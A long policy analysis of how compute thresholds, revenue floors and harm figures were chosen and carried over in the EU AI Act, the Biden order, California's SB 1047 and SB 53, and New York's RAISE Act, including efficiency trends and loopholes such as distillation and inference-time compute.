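Few people have any intuition for 10^25 operations. In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, converted the two main thresholds into dollars. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a developer rented Nvidia H100 chips, then the newest, at $2 an hour and used them at 40 per cent of a maximum speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second. One chip then does 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so for 10^26:

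10^26 / (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. With the older A100 chips, 10^26 cost $119 million before that allowance. These figures cover only computing, at early 2024 prices and with the chips of that time, and exclude salaries and earlier experiments. The Commission, in its questions and answers, gave a higher estimate for 10^25 of tens of millions of euros.

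Converting the thresholds to dollars made the difference between the two laws easier to see. Very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent $10 million. Clark guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. By June 2025, according to Rijo, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, from 12 developers. If only GPT-4 qualified in December 2023, as experts quoted at the time said, the number had grown from one to 33 in 18 months.

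### How 10^26 outlived the order

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, before anyone had replaced its interim figures with permanent ones. By then, California legislators had already taken up the 10^26 figure. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, included 10^26 operations in its definition of a covered model, and the version the legislature passed also included a minimum training cost. The bill treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

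The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked the bill, and its co-founder Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. In a letter quoted by ABC News, Wiener defended the threshold as "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He said developers had already tested the models on the market for highly hazardous capabilities, and the bill would not cover them.

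This reason was new, and better than the one the order had given. Wiener only needed to show that models below 10^26 had turned out to be safe enough, not that models become dangerous at that point. The argument supports a threshold somewhere above the largest tested model, but it would have supported 8 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 about equally well. It also gets weaker over time, because the tests covered models that existed in 2024. As training methods improve, a later model with the same compute may have abilities that nobody has tested.

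Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later California enacted SB 53 with the same 10^26 threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that New York's RAISE Act had a similar threshold and at first also covered models distilled from larger ones, but that amendments in March 2026 replaced its definition with California's. According to the same paper, Illinois's SB 315 and the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, also use 10^26.

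None of these later texts seems to have come with a new argument for 10^26. The most plausible reason for keeping it is consistency. A developer that operates in three states would rather do one calculation than three, and a legislature that copies an existing definition avoids reopening an argument with the industry. Any other shared number would provide the same benefits.

The states kept the same number and way of counting, but the threshold's role had changed. In 2023 it was above every existing model and was meant to give early warning of future ones. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, passed it in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53, so the threshold now applied to some models that people were already using. Wiener's argument for sparing existing models did not apply to a model like Grok 3. The reporting requirements also differed. The order required confidential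 reports to the federal government, whereas California requires developers to publish a transparency report.

### The first-filter defence

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that there is no strong technical basis for these definitions. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's non-profit research division, objected more broadly in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a critique of compute as a legal measure, accepts that developers need a bright line and that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty, but it objects to using FLOP to draw that line.

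Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but they concede that none of these correlations is perfect. If, hypothetically, each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated, compute would correlate with risk at only 0.8³, or about 0.5, and would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can respond to an attack.

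They argue that a crude measure is good enough for a first screen, after which regulators should use evaluations of what each model can do to decide which safeguards it needs. Requirements triggered by a cruder measure should be less burdensome and easier to reverse. For example, a developer might have to secure a large model against theft as a precaution, but could relax that security if tests showed that the model was harmless.

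Other fields use numeric thresholds in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before doing a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. That threshold isn't meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

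*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion, that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and adds that any law using one needs a way to update it. But it also suggests that courts could use training compute as an indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm. A company could then lose a negligence case partly because its model was large. That is a much more serious consequence than further scrutiny, so the article's own warnings about compute as a measure of risk matter more there.

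The filter defence works fairly well against Horowitz's objection. Under the Biden order, a company with a 10^26-operation model that could cure cancer would have had to report it and could then have released it. The defence also helps with Hooker's objection, because a filter needs a much weaker link between compute and risk than a limit does. The cost of a false positive may be small, too. Hacker cites a study that estimated compliance costs at roughly 1 per cent of development costs for models of around 10^24 operations, though it came out during the negotiations, before the final duties were known.

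The defence that a compute threshold is only a filter is weaker for the EU than for the American order, because the EU requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this may appear to go beyond a filter, but they hope that codes of practice will match the required safeguards to each model's evaluation results.

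Heim and Koessler offer a way to choose the threshold's value but do not derive it. They divide models into three groups by where each model stood relative to the frontier in mid-2024.

| Models to include | Training compute in mid-2024 | Reason to start there | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only those beyond the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | New models may have abilities nobody has seen before | May miss risky models that already exist |
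| Those at the frontier as well | 10^25 to 10^26 | The best existing models may show early signs of danger, and governments may want to check developers' claims | More companies to oversee |
| Those just below it as well | 10^24 to 10^25 | A wide margin of safety | Burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless |

The American order took the first approach, and the EU took the second. Heim and Koessler also suggest that a regulator could lower its threshold by a factor of about ten as a buffer, because better fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

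This explains why two governments with similar information chose figures ten times apart. It also means the critics are right on their main point, because the thresholds reflect where developers stood relative to one another and were never estimates of how much compute makes a model dangerous. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the risk from models at different levels of compute is highly uncertain. A stronger technical basis would need evidence that some dangerous ability tends to appear at around a certain amount of compute, and nobody had that evidence in 2023.

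A compute threshold can be crude if someone also examines the models that fall below it. The Commission can designate models below the EU threshold, but California's law gives no agency a similar power. A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would escape California's frontier rules until the legislature changed the definition. A crude threshold is therefore riskier in California, where it is also ten times higher than in the EU.

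## Whether a compute threshold keeps its meaning

The figure of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023, and California now applies it to models trained in 2026. Transferring a threshold across time can fail for the same reasons as transferring it between fields. The number still measures the same thing, but developers now use far more operations than they did in 2023, so more models exceed the threshold every year. Developers also get more ability out of each operation, so a model can stay below the threshold and still have abilities that no model had when the drafters picked the number.

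### More models above the line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports about 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and no known model above 10^26. Six months later, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how far this would go. It projects the total compute that developers would use for training each year, then divides it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. The forecast for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Going from 20 models above 10^25 to 165 in four years would mean about 36 new ones a year.

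The Center for Data Innovation reports that Epoch AI itself projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At a constant growth rate between those two figures, there would be about 56 in 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so forecasts like these depend on outside estimates. Anthropic has since revealed that outsiders usually overestimated the compute behind its models, so the counts may start too high. They may also be too low, because outsiders can't count the models a company keeps for internal use.

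The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover about 200. That is a fault if the purpose was to single out a few exceptional models, but not if it was to cover dangerous models and all 200 could help somebody attack a power grid.

The shortage of skilled evaluators is a bigger problem than the total cost of reviewing so many models. The more time evaluators spend on ordinary models, the less they have for the most worrying ones. At $1 million each, reviewing 165 models would cost $165 million, while a single run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1 billion at the prices Clark used in 2024.

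### More ability from each operation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one scale of ability, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer needs about one-sixth as much compute each year to reach the same point on the scale. An ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would therefore take, three years later,

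10^26 / 6^3 = 10^26 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

This is 1/216 of California's threshold and about 1/22 of the EU's. At Clark's prices, the cost of the training run falls from $104 million to about $480,000.

This calculation assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate every year and for models of every size. It also assumes that a score averaged over many tests tracks the abilities that lawmakers worry about, but skill at designing a pathogen might improve faster or slower than the average. The calculation is also hypothetical because no model on the market had reached 10^26 operations in October 2023.

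The assumption about size is probably wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times more efficient. The calculation above compares a huge run with a much smaller one that produces the same ability. New techniques may help the smaller run less, so the calculation may exaggerate the fall.

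The fall may also have been faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If better methods caused part of the speedup, an average rate that includes earlier years is too low for 2026.

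The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. At threefold a year, the 10^26 of 2023 becomes 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, still below the European threshold of 10^25. At tenfold a year, it becomes 10^23.

### Frontier models below 10^26

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. On 4 December, its chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

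IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that, according to Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, some of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOPs, and much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, not only more computing. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish accepted that publishing these figures put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

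backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. Vladimir Nesov points out there that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

In California, a developer with even one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. But it does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however capable that model is. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

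The disclosure is more serious for proposals that would use compute as a limit. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development under international supervision. It would make algorithmic advances public because it assumes governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and a secret project is easier to hide. Another participant concludes that a pause couldn't last as long as Plan A assumes. Nesov is less sure, because the most dangerous abilities may still need much larger runs.

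### Which meaning to preserve

A lawmaker who wants to correct a fixed threshold has to decide what it was for. A threshold meant to pick out the largest training runs should rise as those runs grow, while one meant to mark a level of ability should fall as training becomes more efficient. The table applies the two growth rates, fourfold a year for the largest runs and sixfold a year for efficiency, to the threshold of 10^26 operations set in October 2023.

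| What stays constant | Threshold in October 2026 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number | 10^26 | More models cross it, while some frontier models stay below |
| Distance from the largest runs | 6.4 × 10^27 | Few or no models cross it, as in 2023 |
| Level of ability | 4.6 × 10^23 | Covers a great many models, including cheap ones |

The last two figures differ by a factor of almost 14,000. In 2023 a lawmaker could leave the threshold's purpose vague, because the largest models were also the most capable and one number could identify both. A regulator who updates the number now has to choose whether it should identify the largest models or the most capable ones.

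### The dispute over 10^25

The American debate over where to set the threshold is largely about these two meanings. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 a starting point. In June 2026 the company published a policy framework that would let governments block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). That month, according to IT之家, it also recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers' models to 10^25.

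A confidential draft bill followed. An Anthropic spokesperson described it as the June framework in legislative form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthropic's reason for the change is that a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. More of its models therefore lie between 10^25 and 10^26, where only the new threshold would cover them. McCandlish also wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

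David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected in October with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". In the opening, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he argued that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

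Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei (2026) set out principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks argued that it could impose costs on smaller developers that richer laboratories would absorb easily, giving those laboratories an advantage.

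The point about costs holds when the costs are fixed. If evaluations and paperwork cost $2 million for any model, they would add about 19 per cent to the cost of a 10^25 run at Clark's 2024 prices and about 0.2 per cent to the cost of a 10^27 run. The forecasts also support the word "eventually", since a company that stays well behind the leaders will still cross a fixed threshold after a few years of ordinary growth.

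The comparison with 10^27 is weaker, and Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened it further. Sacks compared the threshold with the largest training runs, but some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of that compute. A model that used 9 × 10^25 is only nine times above a threshold of 10^25. Anthropic's evidence shows that 10^26 is too high to cover every frontier model, but not that 10^25 is right. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 might cover the same frontier models and fewer small firms.

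IT之家 reports that Anthropic's recommendation covers only large developers. If so, a start-up with an efficient 10^25 FLOP model would be exempt until the company grew, and the definition of "large" would protect small firms more than the compute threshold would.

Some safety advocates have nearly the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft's compute threshold is ten times stricter than California's, but according to Bot Mutiny the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of specified large harms, so the law could cover many models and still stop very few.

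### What the operation count leaves out

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on other methods, and total compute is a less reliable indicator of a model's ability.

Suppose a developer distils a small student model from a larger teacher, which has 200 billion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. At about two operations per parameter per token, generating a trillion tokens of training text takes about 4 × 10^23 operations. If the student's own training takes 8 × 10^24, its total is 8.4 × 10^24 even when the regulator counts the compute used to generate the text, as the EU's recitals suggest. The student stays below the European threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model whose training compute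 was 20 times that threshold. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a small model from a large one, including pruning, which removes less useful parameters.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The developer sets the model tasks, such as mathematical problems, and rewards successful attempts. California and the EU count a computing operation used for this as equal to one used for pre-training, although the scaling laws describe only pre-training. Two models can each be trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, one using 5 per cent of them for reinforcement learning and the other 50 per cent, and be good at quite different things.

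Developers and users can also apply more compute after training by letting a model work longer on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the same models with different token budgets to measure the effect.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, models succeeded only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

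On software engineering tests, increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised performance by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, a medical test, models stopped improving within their usual budgets. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

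A model can handle much longer tasks when a user pays for more tokens, even though its training compute stays the same. A regulator can't fix this by adding the extra operations to the total, because there are too few of them to matter. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so processing 50 million tokens takes about 10^19 operations, which is one millionth of the EU threshold.

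### Loopholes and repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos treat these methods as legal loopholes, because a developer could use them to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They propose a fix for each.

| Method | How it saves counted compute | Proposed repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | The developer improves a model that is already below the line | Count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute |
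| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | An existing model helps to train the new one | Allow for a saving of up to about ten times |
| Expanding a model | The developer enlarges a trained model and continues, with no need to start again | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76 per cent |
| More compute at the time of use | The developer spends less on training and more on each answer | Take this compute into account when applying the threshold |

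They wrote about fine-tuning with the Biden order in mind, and California's definition has since closed most of that gap.

The other repairs replace a count of operations with an estimate. Under the repair for model reuse, a regulator could treat a distilled model that took 2 × 10^24 operations as if it had taken up to 2 × 10^25. The developer could reply that distillation saved only a factor of three, which would put the model back under the European threshold. Both sides could find evidence, since Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates of the savings come from experiments not designed to measure them. Each repair makes the number a better guide to a model's ability but gives up some of the certainty that drew lawmakers to compute.

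How much training compute can be replaced by compute at the time of use is even less settled. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual for each answer can replace about 99 per cent of training compute. Few users will pay that much for ordinary questions, but a well-funded attacker might for one valuable task. A regulator would have to decide which kind of user to assume.

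### Ways to update the number

Heim and Koessler expected that regulators would need to update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. The EU made this fairly easy. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can respond to developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware by changing the threshold and adding benchmarks and other indicators. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the AI Act.

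*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the article has no formula for when to change the threshold or by how much. It cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower theirs to 10^25, so if both proposals succeeded, the EU and the US would exchange thresholds. The power to amend is of limited use until the Commission decides whether to address the growth in the number of models, which calls for a higher threshold, or the growth in efficiency, which calls for a lower one. Adding indicators of ability may help more, because they can distinguish between two models with the same compute.

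California's annual review is slower. It begins more than three years after the Biden order introduced 10^26, and any change still needs a new law. New York and Illinois use the same figure, so a change in California alone would end the consistency that probably helped keep 10^26 in use. Even a prompt annual update would leave a large gap, because at a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, an ability that needs 10^26 operations at one review needs only about 1.7 × 10^25 by the next.

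A threshold set in proportion to the largest training run so far would update itself. Kumar and Manning consider this approach, using the example of a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, so the number of regulated models would not keep growing. But if the largest runs are now around 10^27, the threshold would be about 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would again fall below it. One company could also exempt its rivals by training a single, much larger model. And the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

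Comparing models' abilities avoids some of this. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so an efficient model can qualify however little compute it used, if the Commission designates it. But the standard rises as the best models improve. A model that could help with a serious cyberattack in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the best models and no longer meet the definition.

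An early version of California's vetoed SB 1047, from May 2024, also covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos quote this text. It tied the definition to a fixed level of ability, so the compute needed to qualify would have fallen automatically, to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by 2026 if the requirement fell sixfold a year. It would also have covered more and more models, and each developer would have had to predict its benchmark scores before training. The legislature removed this provision from the final version.

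The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, work with companies on a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. Somebody would still have to test each model for those abilities, which is only possible once the model exists, so a government that wants earlier notice would also need a compute threshold. To keep an annually updated threshold from falling behind between updates, the government would have to set it at about one-sixth of its current best estimate, which would produce more false positives.

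## Revenue, cost and harm figures in frontier AI laws

American frontier AI laws use revenue or cost figures to determine which developers have the main duties, and death and damage figures to determine which harms those duties concern. All the versions below also use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Version | Size test | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Must it be a single incident? |
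| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Training cost above $100 million | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 | Training cost above $100 million, or $5 million for distilled models | 100 or more | $1 billion | No |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Revenue above $100 million | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A scheme or course of conduct also counts |
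| California SB 53, enacted in September 2025 | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same | Same | Yes |

### The cost of a training run

The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 began as a description of what covered models would cost to train. The bill originally defined those models by compute or similar performance, and Senator Wiener's office explained on a California State Senate page that a model at 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million to train. When critics complained that the bill would hurt startups, Wiener made the cost a separate condition. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that he wanted to stress that the bill was only for the very largest models.

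This is the closest any of these figures comes to a derivation, but it only converts 10^26 into dollars, and the two numbers soon diverge. The blogger thezvi explains in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a model now had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds, with cost calculated at average cloud prices. At the prices Clark used in 2024, 10^26 operations cost $69 million before any allowance for failed runs. A developer would therefore have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, and twice that if prices halved. A fixed cost floor works like a compute threshold that rises whenever computing gets cheaper. That suits a lawmaker who wants to exempt firms with small budgets, but not one who wants to keep covering models with a given level of ability.

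New York's original law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same $100 million training-cost threshold. It counted only the final training run, priced at average US cloud rates when training began. The law applied only to developers that had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

The $5 million figure for distilled models probably came from one example. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, suggests that New York added distillation because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 at a reported cost of $6 million. CSIS notes that R1's full development cost seems to have been much higher. A distilled model also counted only if the larger model behind it met New York's definition of a frontier model, so the law would not have covered an equally cheap and capable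 model made in another way.

### How $100 million in revenue became $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue floor until July 2025. In a bill analysis that month, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the bill's author agreed to add one at $100 million to avoid burdening smaller startups. The figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

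The committee presented the change as a response to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which had called compute an imperfect measure. But the same report warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models, and because a size test may catch huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 can still miss the small companies, but it avoids catching the firms that are only experimenting, because a company must also have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations.

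By September the floor had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It gives no calculation for the $500 million figure, which appears to have been negotiated. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected, quoting the California Report to argue that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

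Sparing startups is a reason to have a revenue floor, but it doesn't show that the floor should be $500 million. Suppose the extra duties cost a developer $2 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $100 million and 0.4 per cent for one earning $500 million. A legislature that wanted to cap the burden at 1 per cent would set the floor at $200 million. No one seems to have published such a calculation. The compute threshold also excludes most startups, because they can't afford to cross it.

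New York then copied the figure. Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint in her memorandum about broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a reason to clarify the law, but $500 million in revenue is no more specific than $100 million in computing costs. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027.

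A Massachusetts bill has the same revenue test. In California, whom to cover is still an open question. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists it among the design choices the state faces.

### A small laboratory with a dangerous model

Suppose a laboratory with $300 million in revenue uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon. Under SB 53, the laboratory must publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it does not have to publish a safety framework or the results of any risk assessment, the documents most likely to reveal the danger.

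The penalties are weaker too. The fines in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended New York text, apply only to large developers, and the September analysis describes California's fines the same way. Our small laboratory would be legally required to report an incident but would not face these fines if it didn't.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a young AI company's resources. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent $1 billion on a training run and sold nothing would count as small. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose annual sales had just jumped from $400 million to $2 billion would also count as small until the next calendar year.

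Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will arrange their operations to stay under the revenue threshold. The law makes this harder by counting the revenue of affiliates, so a company can't stay under the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But affiliates include only companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner, so the revenue of a rich investor with a minority stake and no control doesn't count.

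When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection applied to any size threshold. A year later he signed SB 53, which also depends on size. SB 53 requires much less of developers, so a wrongly exempted company mainly avoids disclosure duties, but the law could still give the public just as false a sense of security.

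The July draft required the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature if they found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, and to propose a way to manage that risk. The final law replaced this requirement with annual recommendations on definitions from the Department of Technology.

A revenue floor can still be reasonable if nearly all dangerous models come from companies with large sales. That condition was plausible when only a few companies could afford a frontier training run, but it becomes less so as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls.

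### A size threshold with a published reason

The 45-million-user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act shows what a better-explained size threshold looks like. The act's recitals explain that once a platform reaches a significant share of the population, its risks may have a disproportionate effect on society. They set that share at 10 per cent. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so:

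447 million × 0.10 ≈ 45 million

If the population changes by at least 5 per cent, the act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold so that it again equals about 10 per cent of the population.

The 10 per cent is still a judgement, and the recitals give no reason for preferring it to 5 or 20. But the act uses a quantity related to the harm, because false information or a badly designed feed does more damage when more people see it. Anyone who disagrees with the threshold can argue about what share of the population should matter.

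The $500 million revenue floor has no such link. Revenue might roughly track reach for a popular chatbot, and reach matters for some harms, such as mass persuasion. Reach matters much less for a biological weapon, where one capable user may be enough. The European reasoning would therefore apply to only some of the risks the American laws cover, and it would support counting users instead of dollars.

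### What the harm figures define

California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above its figure for casualties or for damage. These figures set how severe an outcome must be before a developer's duties cover it. Only the word "material" indicates how probable the outcome must be.

Suppose one model has a 40 per cent chance of causing $900 million in damage, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $2 billion. The expected damage is $360 million from the first and $200,000 from the second, yet only the second can count as a catastrophic risk, if somebody decides that 1 in 10,000 is material. To treat the first model as more serious, a law would need to consider probability and severity together.

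According to the July analysis, the figures are set high to cover "only the most dire situations", but it doesn't explain why that meant 100 people or $1 billion. There also seems to be no published reason for the $500 million in SB 1047, or for doubling it in the bills that followed.

The change from 100 people to 50 has no public explanation. The September analysis lists the ways lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 but doesn't mention this change, which widened it. Lawmakers may have lowered the number to make up for limiting the definition to single incidents, but there is no direct evidence for that. CSIS reports that New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill later adopted 50 as well.

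Setting a threshold in both people and dollars also implies an exchange rate. A threshold of 100 people or $1 billion equates one death or serious injury with $10 million in property damage. With 50 people and the same dollar figure, the rate is $20 million. Nothing suggests that lawmakers meant to double the value of a life relative to property, and they probably didn't calculate such a rate, since they counted a death and a serious injury equally.

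### Forty-nine deaths

California's figure counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that kills 49 people reaches it if it also seriously injures at least two others. Most attacks that kill dozens of people would also injure some of the survivors.

The exact number matters even less when a developer is assessing what its model might do before any attack, because nobody can forecast whether a chemical weapon would kill 49 people or 60. The risk can still qualify if the most likely toll is 20 but there is a realistic chance of 200.

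The cutoff matters more after an incident, because a developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Suppose an attack could easily have killed thousands but killed 49 and injured nobody else. A regulator could argue that the catastrophic risk materialised and that the death toll was low only by luck. The developer could reply that the harm was too small to meet the legal definition. This ambiguity could deprive regulators of reports on near misses, which are among the most useful they can get.

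Other parts of the same definition have no such cutoff. A developer must report a single injury if it results from losing control of a model or from the theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In the EU, one death can count as a serious incident, and CSIS notes that the EU's code of practice gives developers ten days to report it. A low threshold makes more sense for reporting than for deciding which risks need a published safety plan, because reporting a minor incident takes little effort.

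### A billion dollars in small harms

A model that runs an online fraud without human supervision and steals $2,000 from each of 500,000 people causes exactly $1 billion in losses, so one more victim would put the total over the threshold. California's list of covered conduct includes theft by false pretences. But if each theft is a separate incident, each involves a loss of only $2,000, far below the threshold.

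Under the July draft, the whole fraud would probably have counted as one "scheme, or course of conduct". New York's original law did not require a single incident either. The enacted texts both require one, but their definitions don't specify when related events count as a single incident. A court might treat a coordinated fraud as one incident, especially if one command started it, but a developer can't be sure of that.

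There is good reason to limit which harms are added together. A model with 500 million users would cause $1 billion in damage if its mistakes and petty scams cost each user $2. If those losses counted, the definition would cover nearly every popular model and no longer single out catastrophes. The July wording handled this better than the final one because it included harms with a common plan and left out unrelated ones.

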